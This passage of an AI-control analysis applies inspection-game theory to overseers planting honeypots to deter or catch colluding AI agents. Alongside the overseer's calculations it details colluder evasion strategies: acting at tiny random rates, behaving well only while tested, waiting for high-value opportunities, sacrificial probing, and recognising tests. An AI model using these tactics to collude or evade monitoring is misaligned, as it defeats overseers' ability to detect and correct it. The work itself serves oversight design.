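So far we have calculated the colluder's best response to a fixed honeypot share. But the overseer chooses the share and can change it later. Once agents stop accepting honeypots, running them looks like a waste of money. If the overseer then stops running them, collusion becomes safe again.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s. Researchers have since applied these games to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

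### When neither side commits

Suppose the overseer and the colluder each act without knowing what the other will do. The honeypots are perfectly realistic, and the colluder's payoffs are again 15 and 22. Running a honeypot lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, and a catch raises it by 20 (both figures are invented).

If the colluder always accepted, the overseer would gain 20 from each honeypot at a cost of 1, so it would plant many. The colluder would then decline everything, the overseer would stop planting honeypots, and the colluder would start accepting again. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent.

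The colluder's payoffs determine the honeypot share, because the colluder is indifferent when honeypots make up G/(G + L) of all offers. This share is 41%, or 68 honeypots per 100 genuine opportunities. The rate of collusion depends on the overseer's payoffs. If the colluder accepts a fraction q of offers, planting a honeypot raises the overseer's payoff by 20q on average and lowers it by 1, so the overseer is indifferent when q is 1/20, or 5%.

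A signal makes both numbers worse for the overseer. The colluder still accepts 5% of honeypots, because that is what makes them break even, but it accepts genuine partners Λ times as often. As long as the cost of a honeypot divided by the value of a catch is below α,

rate of collusion = Λ × (cost of a honeypot)/(value of a catch).

With the weak signal (Λ = 2.5), 12.5% of genuine opportunities end in collusion. With the strong one (Λ = 7), 35% do.

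### Do harsher penalties reduce collusion?

The rate of collusion does not depend on the loss L. If the overseer doubles L from 22 to 44, the equilibrium number of honeypots falls from 68 to 34 per 100 genuine opportunities, but colluders with no signal still accept 5% of offers.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that harsher penalties do not reduce crime in equilibrium. In his example, drivers decide whether to speed and police decide whether to patrol. Drivers prefer to speed if police are absent and obey if they are present, while police prefer to patrol only if drivers are speeding. A higher fine makes speeding less attractive at first, but the police respond by patrolling less, and in the new equilibrium drivers speed as often as before. Rewarding drivers for obeying the limit has the same effect, because it also changes only the drivers' payoffs.

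Tsebelis accuses Becker and other economists of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", treating a rational opponent as if it were part of nature. The chance of meeting a patrol depends on how people drive, unlike the chance of rain, which is the same whether or not they carry umbrellas. He argues that the result also holds when the two sides are unsure of each other's payoffs, and when they simply shift over time towards whatever has worked better.

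Tsebelis advises changing the monitor's payoffs to reduce offending. Here, that means making honeypots cheaper or catches more valuable. Halving the cost of a honeypot to 0.5 would halve the rate of collusion to 2.5%, although the overseer would still plant 68 honeypots. Harsher penalties would save money but not reduce collusion. Tsebelis expects managers who can set an organisation's penalties to raise them so that they can monitor less.

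Tsebelis offers little evidence from real crime. He cites a 1978 review by Nagin for the National Academy of Sciences, which found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. Tsebelis calls this support indirect, and the review's failure to confirm deterrence is not evidence that penalties don't deter.

The claim also depends on assumptions that may not hold for honeypots, such as that the overseer can always plant the equilibrium number. Suppose it can plant at most 50 honeypots per 100 genuine opportunities. At L = 22 this is below the threshold of 68, so colluders accept everything. At L = 44 the threshold falls to 34, which the overseer can reach, and the rate of collusion falls from 100% to 5%. A harsher penalty can therefore greatly reduce collusion when the overseer is short of honeypots.

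Each additional honeypot may also cost more than the last, since the overseer will probably use its easiest ideas first. If that cost is proportional to the number already running, halving the number from 68 to 34 halves the cost of adding one more. The rate of collusion falls from 5% to 2.5%, so part of the deterrent effect survives.

A penalty can also change what a catch is worth to the overseer. If shutting down a caught agent destroys work worth 10, a catch is worth 10 instead of 20, and the rate of collusion rises to 10%. The harsher penalty then leads to more collusion than Tsebelis predicts. If shutdown instead removes an agent that would have done further damage, a catch is worth more and collusion falls.

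Lastly, the effect of a higher penalty depends on how quickly each side reacts. Tsebelis accepts that a higher penalty reduces offending in the short run, before the police adjust. If an overseer sets its honeypot budget once a year and its agents react within hours, the short run lasts nearly all year.

### Choosing the share first

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, studied an inspector who can announce a randomised strategy in advance. The other player has promised to comply, so it can't openly threaten to break its word. Similarly, a colluder can't announce its strategy without exposing itself.

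*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the modern proof. The inspector commits to the same inspection rate as in the game without commitment, and the other player complies with certainty instead of violating some of the time. At that rate, the other player does equally well by complying or violating. But if it violated, the inspector could raise the rate very slightly and make complying strictly better, a point von Stengel credits to Maschler.

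Tsebelis argues that his result survives when the police move first, because if they patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, drivers would obey and the police would want to cut back. This holds for police who can change their rate later, but police who have committed to a rate can't cut back. Von Stengel's proof supports Tsebelis on the rate of inspection but not on the rate of offending.

The next table compares the two cases per 100 genuine opportunities, assuming the overseer loses 50 from each successful collusion. Without commitment, the value of the catches exactly offsets the loss from planting honeypots, so the overseer's net loss comes only from collusion. With commitment, its only loss comes from planting honeypots.

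| Signal | Honeypots without commitment | Collusions | Overseer's loss | Honeypots with commitment | Collusions | Overseer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 5 | 250 | 69 | 0 | 69 |
| Weak | 170 | 12.5 | 625 | 171 | 0 | 171 |
| Strong | 477 | 35 | 1,750 | 478 | 0 | 478 |

The overseer plants almost the same number of honeypots whether or not it commits to keeping them. Committing helps because the colluder then knows they will stay. Becker's calculation and the thresholds in the earlier sections implicitly assume this commitment.

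Commitment isn't always in the overseer's interest. If the harm to it from each collusion were less than about 14, it would do better without commitment, because it would value the catches more than it minded the collusion. This could apply to an overseer that mainly wants to identify the colluders among its agents and stages only harmless opportunities. It probably doesn't apply where collusion could do serious damage.

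### Why agents might not believe the announcement

If the announced honeypot rate deters collusion, the honeypots catch no one, which gives the overseer a reason to quietly stop planting them. An agent that expects this will not believe the announcement. For ordinary inspections, von Stengel suggests deciding at random, using a roulette wheel or another device whose probability the other side can verify. An overseer could have software insert honeypots at a fixed rate, pay for them in advance, and let an outside auditor confirm the total.

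Pawlick and colleagues note that cybersecurity models often have the defender commit to a strategy first, assuming that attackers will observe it and react. This assumption fits honeypots badly, because they work only if attackers can't tell which machines are honeypots. The overseer has to prove how many honeypots there are without revealing how to recognise them.

The overseer should also avoid confirming afterwards which offers were honeypots. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a limited number of inspections, and the other player sees each one. That player complies while any inspections remain, then violates as often as it can. Suppose an agent expects four offers, two of them honeypots, and wants to collude once. If it never learns which of the offers it declined were honeypots, each offer it receives has a 50% chance of being one, and it declines all four.

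If the overseer identifies each honeypot afterwards, von Stengel's formulas give the best order for using them. The first offer should be a honeypot with probability 32%, and the later probabilities depend on how many honeypots are left. The agent then waits. There is a 21% chance that both honeypots appear before the last offer, in which case the agent can collude without risk. Unlike a traffic patrol, which can't avoid being seen, a honeypot can stay secret after an agent declines it.

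If every colluder declines, the only agents that still accept honeypots are those that misunderstood the offer or didn't weigh the consequences. The overseer may want to excuse them, but if agents learn that it excuses everyone it catches, L falls to zero. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) found that announcing the inspection procedure in advance still leads to compliance under reasonable assumptions, even when inspections can raise false alarms. The overseer could make honeypots harder to accept by mistake, for example by requiring the agent to confirm that it understands what it is agreeing to.

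### The best share when honeypots choose how to look

Xu and colleagues study a game in which honeypots can look busy or quiet, and they show what a defender loses by not committing. They also find that the best honeypot share for the defender always lies at one of the two boundaries between their three regimes.

The attacker's behaviour changes only at the boundaries between regimes. In the two regimes with fewer honeypots, the attacker hits honeypots often enough to cover the cost of each one, so the defender should add more until reaching the next boundary. Above the upper boundary, each honeypot costs more than it brings in, so the defender should cut back to just above that boundary.

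In the numerical example where half of the normal machines look busy, the boundaries are at 12% and 28% honeypots, as a share of all machines. The defender does best just above 28%, or about 39 honeypots per 100 normal machines. It then loses 17.9 per normal machine, compared with about 28 at the lower boundary.

Even at this best share, attackers leave the quiet machines alone but still attack 80% of the busy ones, because making a honeypot look busy subtracts 80 from the defender's payoff and an attack on it adds only 100.

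Xu and colleagues do not consider commitment, but its effect can be calculated from their payoffs. In the equilibrium, about 35% of the honeypots look busy. If the defender committed to keeping that proportion busy and ran slightly more honeypots of both kinds, attackers would no longer expect to gain from attacking. The defender's loss per normal machine would fall from 17.9 to about 12.8, and all of the remaining loss would come from running honeypots.

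Xu and colleagues also ask whether players would find the equilibrium by learning. They use a process called fictitious play, in which each player assumes that the other will keep acting with the frequencies seen so far and chooses the best response. They prove that this leads to the equilibrium if the defender keeps the honeypot share slightly away from the boundary, where more than one equilibrium exists. In a simulation of 100,000 rounds, the attacker's frequencies settled near 80% for busy machines and zero for quiet ones after about 10,000 rounds.

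Learning of this kind leads to the equilibrium without commitment, so an overseer can't count on experience alone to end collusion. 10,000 rounds is also a long time if agents can do harm in each one. The players in the simulation know the honeypot share from the start and have to learn only each other's strategies, whereas a colluder would usually have to estimate the share as well.

### Secrecy or announcement?

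A colluder acts on what it believes the honeypot share is. If it has only one offer to consider, only its average estimate matters. For example, if it thinks the share is equally likely to be 20% or 70%, its average estimate is 45%. This is above the threshold of 41%, so the colluder declines, as it would if it knew the share was 45%.

When several offers are still to come, a colluder that is unsure of the honeypot share has a reason to experiment. If it accepts one offer and the partner turns out to be genuine, the lower share becomes more likely and the next offer looks safer. The table gives the colluder's expected total if it keeps accepting offers until a honeypot catches it.

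| Offers expected | Share known to be 45% | Share equally likely to be 20% or 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| 2 | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −3.1 | +1.7 |

With three offers, a colluder that is uncertain about the share of honeypots starts accepting, while one that knows the share still declines. An overseer whose share is above the threshold therefore has good reason to announce it. Experimenting is even more attractive to a group of agents, because one agent with little to lose can test an offer for all the others. Some agents in the July 2026 incident were willing to sacrifice themselves in this way.

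Secrecy makes sense for an overseer that has fewer honeypots than its agents think. If the true share is 30% and they believe it is 45%, learning the truth would encourage them to collude. But agents may reason that an overseer with plenty of honeypots would have said so, and take silence as a sign that the share is low.

Exaggerating the honeypot rate carries a similar risk. Suppose an overseer announces 45%, and a colluder thinks there is a 90% chance that this is true and a 10% chance that the real rate is 20%. Its average estimate is 42.5%, so it declines an offer to collude. If it then hears that two other agents accepted offers and both found genuine partners, its estimate falls to 40.2% and it accepts.

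This can happen to an honest overseer too. If the true share is 45%, two accepted offers will both be genuine 30% of the time. If the overseer announced 60%, the colluder would have to hear of four successes and no failures before it changed its mind. With a true share of 60%, four offers are all genuine only 2.6% of the time. A margin above the threshold therefore protects the announcement against bad luck as well as errors in estimating G and L.

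### When there are too few honeypots

Suppose an overseer has ten channels with 100 genuine opportunities each, and the colluders have the weak signal. The overseer needs 171 honeypots per channel, or 1,710 in total, to deter them completely, but it can plant only 850.

The first 43 honeypots in a channel make colluders follow their signal, which prevents 50 collusions. Preventing the other 50 takes 128 more honeypots. The overseer should therefore bring every channel up to 43 before it raises any to 171.

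The last column of the table is for colluders that have a continuous score as accurate as the weak signal and always choose the best cut-off.

| Allocation | Honeypots used | Collusions, weak signal | Collusions, adjustable cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 in every channel | 850 | 500 | about 560 |
| 171 in four channels, none in six | 684 | 600 | about 700 |
| 171 in four, 43 in three, none in three | 813 | 450 | about 650 |
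| 171 in three, 43 in seven | 814 | 350 | about 660 |

Against a yes-or-no signal, the last allocation is the best available and leaves 150 fewer collusions than an even spread. It works only if colluders know which three channels have the extra honeypots. If they know only the total, they face about 81 honeypots per 100 genuine opportunities whichever channel they use. They then follow their signal in every channel, and collusions return to 500.

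*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) analyses the same choice for traffic police. If there are too few police to make speeding unprofitable on average, hiding their positions leads drivers to speed everywhere, while announcing them deters speeding on the roads they patrol. If there are enough police, hiding their positions deters speeding on every road.

The same reversal occurs with honeypots when colluders have no signal and the threshold is 69 per 100 genuine opportunities. If the overseer has 400 honeypots for the ten channels and keeps their location secret, colluders face an average of 40 per channel and accept all 1,000 genuine opportunities. If the overseer instead puts 69 in each of five channels and announces which ones, it prevents 500 collusions. With 850 honeypots, the average is 85, which is above the threshold, so spreading them evenly stops collusion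 in every channel and the overseer has no reason to concentrate them.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, explain why police may benefit from watching some groups much more closely than others, even when the groups are identical. They tested the theory on Belgian data about speeding. The reason is clearest when deterrence has a threshold, because monitoring below it achieves nothing and the police can use it better elsewhere. An overseer could choose the three heavily monitored channels at random each week and announce them, so every channel gets a turn.

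This strategy is less reliable against colluders that can adjust their cut-off, because they have no sharp thresholds for the overseer to exploit. Against them, the uneven allocation that was best against the weak signal leaves about 100 more collusions than an even spread. Concentration still helps when there are very few honeypots. With 300, putting 100 in each of three channels leaves about 850 collusions, compared with about 920 for an even spread. An overseer that doesn't know which kind of colluder it faces is safer spreading 850 honeypots evenly, which leaves 500 to 560 collusions in either case.

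Colluders may also move to the less monitored channels. If everyone in the three heavily monitored channels takes their genuine opportunities to the other seven, each of those seven has about 143 genuine opportunities and still only 43 honeypots. That is too few even to make colluders follow their signal, so they accept everyone, and all 1,000 genuine opportunities end in collusion. If the overseer adds its 36 unused honeypots to the seven channels, those channels can absorb about 84 of the 300 displaced opportunities before colluders start ignoring their signal. Announced crackdowns therefore suit channels that agents can't easily leave, such as those tied to a particular task or tool.

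When the budget is small, raising the penalty may work better than any way of dividing the honeypots among channels. If the overseer could raise the penalty L from 22 to 45, full deterrence against the weak signal would take only 84 honeypots per channel. Spreading 850 honeypots evenly would then end collusion in all ten channels, provided the agents believed that the honeypots would stay.

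## What acting only rarely does to the audit budget

An overseer can plant honeypots to deter colluders or to catch them. A colluder that acts only rarely is much harder to catch, but usually no harder to deter.

At an acting rate (ε) of 0.001, a colluder randomly ignores 999 of every 1,000 offers it would otherwise accept. AI agents often start a task with no memory of earlier ones, so deciding at random each time may be the only way they can limit how often they collude. Current models may not be able to hold such a low rate reliably, but a cautious overseer should plan for models that can.

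Suppose the colluder faces n honeypots and M genuine opportunities. A honeypot catches the colluder only if the colluder misreads it as genuine and then acts, which happens with probability εα. If the partner always accepts, a genuine opportunity ends in collusion with probability ε(1 − β).

### Catching a colluder before deployment

If the overseer tests an agent with n honeypots before deploying it, the chance of at least one catch is

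1 − (1 − εα)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, the overseer needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − εα) ≈ 3/(εα).

| Acting rate ε | Weak signal (α = 0.2) | Strong signal (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 149 | 299 |
| 0.01 | 1,497 | 2,995 |
| 0.001 | about 15,000 | about 30,000 |

Food inspectors use the same formula. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service, lists 29 samples for a 95% chance of finding a violation that affects 10% of products, and 2,995 for one that affects 0.1%.

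Unlike contaminated food, a colluder can choose its own rate, but if it acts too rarely it achieves nothing. Suppose it sets ε so that it expects one success in M genuine opportunities, which gives it a 63% chance of at least one. Then ε = 1/[(1 − β)M], and the number of honeypots needed for a 95% chance of a catch is about

3ΛM.

With M = 100,000 and the weak signal, the colluder acts on one promising offer in 50,000, and the overseer needs 750,000 honeypots. With the strong signal, the overseer needs 2.1 million. A colluder that wants ten successes has to act ten times as often, so the overseer needs only a tenth as many honeypots.

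Published safety tests are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight sets of test prompts, the largest of which had 2,100. A colluder with the weak signal and ε = 0.0005 would pass a honeypot test of that size 81% of the time, and could then expect 25 successes in 100,000 genuine opportunities.

Large developers can run bigger tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5 models. The method takes real conversations and has a new model write the next reply. This is less work than building honeypots, because nobody has to invent the situations. Williams and colleagues also warn that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.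 The chance is about 10%.

### What a clean test shows

The approximation behind the detection budget is known in medicine as the rule of three. If no patient in a trial of n people has a particular side effect, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that the rule's origin is unknown and that medical authors first discussed it in 1975. Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising it in 1983.

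When researchers report that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. For honeypots, thoroughness corresponds to α and the number of patients to n.

If an agent accepts none of 15,000 honeypots, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.0002 on εα. The colluder accepts genuine partners Λ times as often as honeypots, so the limit for genuine opportunities is 0.0005 with the weak signal. This result is therefore compatible with up to 50 successes in 100,000 genuine opportunities.

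How much a clean test should reassure the overseer also depends on its prior belief. By Bayes' rule, a clean test multiplies the odds that the agent is a colluder by (1 − εα)ⁿ, assuming that honest agents never accept honeypots. Suppose the overseer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is a colluder. If a colluder has the weak signal and acts on one promising offer in 1,000 (ε = 0.001), a clean test with 15,000 honeypots lowers that probability to about 5%. If it acts on only one in 50,000, the probability falls only to 48.5%.

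Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, a clean test has to divide those odds by 100 instead of 20. At ε = 0.001, that raises the number of honeypots from 15,000 to about 23,000.

Another approach is to decide during testing when to stop. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes updating an upper bound on the probability of failures that have not yet appeared, and stopping once the bound falls below a chosen threshold. To rule out a colluder that aims for one success in 100,000 opportunities, the threshold would have to be about 4 in a million.

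### Many runs of a few designs

The detection formula treats each honeypot as an independent trial, but Kaur warns that test prompts built from shared templates often break this assumption. If 25 prompts share a template and their results have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction reduces the effective number of independent trials to about 29% of the number of prompts.

The main danger for honeypots is that the colluder recognises a whole design. Suppose it recognises 80% of designs every time and never recognises the other 20%. With ten designs, there is an 11% chance that it recognises them all, and running each one a million times doesn't reduce that chance.

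The overseer can catch a colluder with ε = 0.001 using far fewer than 15,000 designs if it runs each one many times. Running a single design 3,000 times gives a 95% chance of a catch if the colluder can't recognise it. With 15 designs and 3,000 runs of each, the overall chance is about 96%. That takes 45,000 runs instead of 15,000, but far less design work. The overseer must also reset the agent between runs so that the agent doesn't notice the repetition.

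The overseer may be able to estimate the risk before the agent acts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, even when the model had not yet given one. For some behaviours, they read this directly from the probabilities the model assigned to particular words. They then used the highest values in a small test to predict the highest in a larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

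If a colluder's randomness comes from the choice of its last few words, this method could reveal an acting rate of one in 50,000 without ever catching the colluder in the act. It would work less well if the colluder first reasoned at length, or tied its decision to something in the task, such as the last digits of a file name. The probability of acting would then be close to zero in most tasks and close to one in a few.

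### Discovery sampling

Auditors who look for rare fraud use a method called discovery sampling, described in *Statistical Sampling*, a manual from the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. They decide what rate of fraud would be intolerable and how sure they want to be of finding at least one case at that rate. They then examine randomly chosen items until they find a case or finish the sample. In the manual's example, the intolerable rate is 1%, or five bad items out of 500. If there are five, a sample of 225 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the auditors find one, they can extend the review, perhaps to all 500 items.

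At the same 1% rate, auditors would need to examine 299 items from a very large population. They need fewer here because each item they examine leaves fewer that could hide fraud. Honeypots don't have this advantage because they are added to the genuine opportunities rather than drawn from them, so all M genuine opportunities remain however many honeypots the overseer runs.

An overseer could instead sample the records of real interactions. If exactly one of 100,000 genuine opportunities ended in collusion, reviewing 95,000 of them would give a 95% chance of finding it. That is far fewer than 750,000 honeypots, and the number doesn't depend on the colluder's signal, because there is no decoy to recognise. But the review comes after the damage, and it works only if the reviewer can recognise collusion from the record. Honeypots avoid this second problem because the overseer already knows that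 accepting one shows a willingness to collude.

GAO also tells auditors that finding one error shows that the error rate is at least the intolerable rate. That conclusion is too strong, because if only one of the 500 items were bad, the sample of 225 would still include it 45% of the time. Likewise, catching an agent once shows that it will accept a honeypot, but gives little information about how often.

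### Why rarity does not raise the deterrence budget

Now suppose that the overseer mixes the honeypots into deployment. A colluder that follows its signal and acts at rate ε expects

ε × [(1 − h)(1 − β)G − hαL]

per encounter. The acting rate multiplies gains and losses alike, so it cannot turn an expected loss into an expected gain. The deterrence budget is therefore the same as for a colluder that always acts:

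n = ΛM × G/L.

For 100,000 genuine opportunities, this is about 170,000 honeypots with the weak signal and 477,000 with the strong one. The next table compares the two budgets for the weak signal.

| Acting rate ε | Expected successes if nothing stops the colluder | Honeypots for a 95% chance of a catch | Honeypots to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 14 | 170,000 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 15,000 | 170,000 |
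| 0.00002 | 1 | 750,000 | 170,000 |

Catching a colluder that always acts takes far fewer honeypots than deterring it, but catching one that aims for a single success takes 3L/G, or 4.4, times as many as deterring it. This ratio falls as the prize, G, grows. If G were 100 times L, deterring the colluder would take 25 million honeypots, while catching it would still take 750,000.

Von Stengel proved a similar result for a game in which the inspector has a limited number of inspections and play ends at the first catch. The inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the other player intends. This holds only if the penalty is proportional to what the violator would have gained from that violation. It fails, for example, if a violator who gets caught also has to repay all earlier gains.

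### Which comes first, success or capture

Some colluders may keep accepting offers even above the deterrence threshold, perhaps because they don't believe the overseer's announcement or don't care about the penalty. Suppose such a colluder continues until a honeypot catches it. Each encounter can end in success, in capture or in neither. Encounters that end in neither only delay the outcome, so the probability that a success comes first is

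(1 − β)/[(1 − β) + rα] = Λ/(Λ + r).

The acting rate cancels here too. At the deterrence threshold, r = ΛG/L and the formula becomes

L/(G + L),

which is 22/37, or about 59%. An overseer with just enough honeypots to deter rational colluders will therefore usually suffer at least one success from a colluder that isn't deterred. On average, this colluder succeeds L/G, or about 1.5, times before capture. Those successes are worth 22 in total, exactly what it loses when a honeypot catches it, so at the threshold it breaks even.

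| Honeypots per genuine opportunity | Success comes first, weak signal | Success comes first, strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 93% |
| 1.7 | 59% | 80% |
| 4.8 | 34% | 59% |
| 10 | 20% | 41% |
| 50 | 5% | 12% |

If a single success could be catastrophic, an overseer that can't rely on deterrence needs many more honeypots. To keep the chance of an early success at 5%, it needs 19Λ honeypots per genuine opportunity, or 47.5 with the weak signal. For 100,000 genuine opportunities, it needs 4.75 million honeypots.

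These percentages assume that the deployment lasts until the colluder succeeds or gets caught. At the weak signal's threshold, a colluder with ε = 1 does one or the other after about three encounters on average. One that acts on only one promising offer in 50,000 may do neither in the whole deployment. With 100,000 genuine opportunities and 170,000 honeypots, there is a 48% chance that it succeeds first, a 33% chance that a honeypot catches it first and a 19% chance that neither happens. Acting rarely therefore gives the colluder more time, which is useful if it expects oversight to weaken, but not if it expects the overseer to replace it soon.

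Even if this colluder carries on after a success, the 170,000 honeypots have only a 49% chance of catching it. An overseer that plants them and catches nobody can't tell whether its agents have given up colluding or merely do it very rarely.

### When restraint pays

If honeypots run throughout deployment and a single catch brings the full penalty, a colluder has no reason to act only rarely. Below the deterrence threshold, acting less often only reduces its expected profit. Above the threshold, it does best by never acting. Under other rules, acting rarely can be the better strategy.

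The clearest case is a test that ends before deployment. Suppose the overseer runs 15,000 honeypots during testing and none afterwards, and the colluder can't tell which phase it is in. At ε = 1, a honeypot catches it almost at once, so it never meets a genuine partner. At lower rates, it passes the test with probability of about e^(−εαn), and its expected payoff is

e^(−εαn) × [ε(1 − β)MG + L] − L.

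This is highest at

ε = 1/(αn) − L/[(1 − β)MG],

which is about 0.0003 with the weak signal and M = 100,000. The colluder then passes the test 40% of the time and goes on to succeed about 15 times. Its average payoff is about +78, compared with −22 if it always acts. But the best rate falls to zero at n = ΛMG/L, which is again about 170,000 honeypots. Restraint makes collusion more profitable below the threshold without raising the threshold itself.

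When there are too few honeypots to deter collusion, testing first can still be better for the overseer than mixing them into deployment. In this example, the colluder succeeds about 6 times on average if the overseer tests first. If the overseer instead spreads the 15,000 honeypots through deployment, a colluder following the weak signal succeeds about 17 times before capture.

This advantage disappears if the colluder can tell when testing has ended, because it can decline everything during the test and then collude with half of its genuine partners, 50,000 in all. Conventional tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from every type of conventional test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rates for their simulated deployments, which began with real conversations, were much closer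 to the rate for real use, which is another reason to build honeypots from real materials.

Acting rarely also helps a colluder if the overseer punishes only repeated offences, which it might do because honest agents sometimes accept honeypots by mistake. If honest agents accept one honeypot in 10,000, then 170,000 honeypots produce about 17 mistakes on average, and a colluder aiming for one success adds only about 0.7 catches.

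Suppose the overseer spreads the 170,000 honeypots and 100,000 genuine opportunities evenly over 100 weeks, and shuts down an agent only if it accepts two honeypots in the same week. A colluder that has the weak signal and always acts succeeds about three times before it is caught a second time, and its average payoff is about +22. If it instead acts with probability ε = 0.0002, it succeeds about nine times on average, has an 80% chance of never being shut down, and has an average payoff of about +130.

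Under this rule, no number of honeypots deters collusion completely, because a colluder can always expect to gain if it acts rarely enough. Halving an already low acting rate halves the expected gain, but it cuts the chance of two catches in one week to about a quarter of what it was. The overseer can avoid this by investigating after a single catch, as auditors do in discovery sampling. More honeypots won't reveal much about a suspect that acts very rarely, so the overseer has to examine what the agent did and why.

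The third case is a prize that the colluder needs to win only once. If the agent knows when it has succeeded, it can stop, and acting rarely gives it no advantage. But copies of an agent that share no memory may keep accepting offers after one of them has won, which exposes them to honeypots with no further gain. The next table shows the payoffs with the weak signal and half a honeypot per genuine opportunity, in a long deployment where only a success before capture counts.

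| Policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always act, and stop after the first success | +8.8 |
| Never know of a success, and always act | −9.5 |
| Never know of a success, and aim for one | +4.7 |

A colluder with one goal and no memory therefore has a good reason to act at the rate that takes 750,000 honeypots to detect.

### When a catch wipes out earlier gains

The overseer may be able to undo earlier collusion when it catches an agent, for example by reversing the agent's changes to a codebase. The colluder then has more to lose after each success. Mathematicians call this the burglar's problem, and *The Monotone Case Approach* (2017) extends it to gangs. A single burglar gains *a* on average from each burglary and escapes each time with probability *p*, but loses everything if the police catch him. He should stop once his total reaches *ap*/(1 − *p*). If he escapes nine times out of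 ten, that total is nine times his average haul.

A colluder also loses L when a honeypot catches it, so it should stop once its gains reach

GΛ/r − L.

With the weak signal and one honeypot per genuine opportunity, this is 15.5. The colluder has gained 15 after one success and 30 after two, so it stops after the second. With one honeypot for every two genuine opportunities, it stops after the fourth. The colluder has nothing to forfeit before its first success, so the threshold for deterring it completely is still ΛG/L.

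An overseer that can reverse past collusion therefore limits how often a colluder succeeds, even if the overseer has planted too few honeypots to deter the first attempt. This limit holds only if the colluder remembers its successes, and it doesn't apply to collusion that nobody can reverse, such as leaking a secret.

### Waiting for valuable opportunities

A colluder can also act rarely by being selective. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 genuine opportunities are worth 1,500 each and the rest are worth 15 each. A colluder that accepts only the valuable ones acts on one opportunity in 1,000. A colluder that acts at random with ε = 0.001 acts on the same fraction, but the two require very different tests.

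If all the honeypots imitate ordinary opportunities, the selective colluder ignores them, so no number of them would catch it. If the overseer can imitate the valuable opportunities, 14 such honeypots give it a 95% chance of catching a selective colluder that has the weak signal. For a colluder that acts at random, the same chance requires about 15,000 honeypots of either kind. An overseer that doesn't know what its agents are waiting for could run 14 honeypots for each type of opportunity it can think of. With 1,000 types, that would be 14,000 honeypots, about as many as for random restraint, and the colluder might still be waiting for a type the overseer hadn't thought of.

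Deterring the selective colluder takes more honeypots than catching it. When the prize is 1,500, deterrence takes 170 honeypots per genuine opportunity, or about 17,000 for the 100 valuable opportunities. This adds only about 10% to the 170,000 required for the ordinary ones. In general, the deterrence budget is Λ/L times the total value of all genuine opportunities, but the overseer has to place the honeypots in proportion to each opportunity's value. If it spread all 187,000 evenly, there would be fewer than two for each valuable opportunity.

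Violations can also differ in value in von Stengel's game. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the most valuable theft may be the one that completes a bomb. The inspector can use one schedule for all the thefts because the penalty rises with the value of the attempted theft. An AI agent that is shut down loses the same amount whatever it was attempting, so the overseer has to match the honeypots to what the agent could gain from each violation.

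Williams and colleagues suggest handling very rare failures by oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting the estimated rate. This helps against a selective colluder if the overseer knows which opportunities to oversample, but not against a colluder that acts at the same random rate everywhere. Jones and colleagues' forecasts have a similar weakness because they rely on the ten highest-risk queries in the test. If none of the test's queries resembles the opportunity the colluder is waiting for, there is nothing to extrapolate from.

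A colluder can also act rarely by accepting only offers that look exceptionally genuine. Unlike turning down offers at random, this raises the number of honeypots needed to deter the colluder.

### When both partners act at random

Random restraint is much less effective for two agents that have to act together. If both have the same signal and each decides independently whether to act, a genuine opportunity ends in collusion with probability ε²(1 − β)². A honeypot always cooperates, so it catches a colluder with probability εα. If the agents cut ε to a tenth of its value, their successes fall to a hundredth but their exposure falls only to a tenth.

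To expect one success in M genuine opportunities, each agent now has to act at a rate of 1/[(1 − β)√M]. The overseer can then catch a given agent with 95% probability by using about

3Λ√M

honeypots. With the weak signal and M = 100,000, the agents act on about one promising offer in 160, and the overseer needs about 2,400 honeypots instead of 750,000.

The deterrence threshold falls as well, because a partner that usually does nothing is worth less. If an unanswered offer carries no penalty, the threshold is

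n = ΛM × ε(1 − β)G/L.

| Acting rate of both agents | Honeypots to deter, weak signal, M = 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85,000 |
| 0.1 | 8,500 |
| 0.01 | 850 |
| 0.001 | 85 |

If an unanswered offer costs the colluder 5, collusion doesn't pay at any acting rate below 0.5, even with no honeypots at all.

It doesn't help the colluding agents if one makes offers at random and the other accepts every offer it gets, because the rarer genuine offers are, the more likely any given offer is to come from a honeypot.

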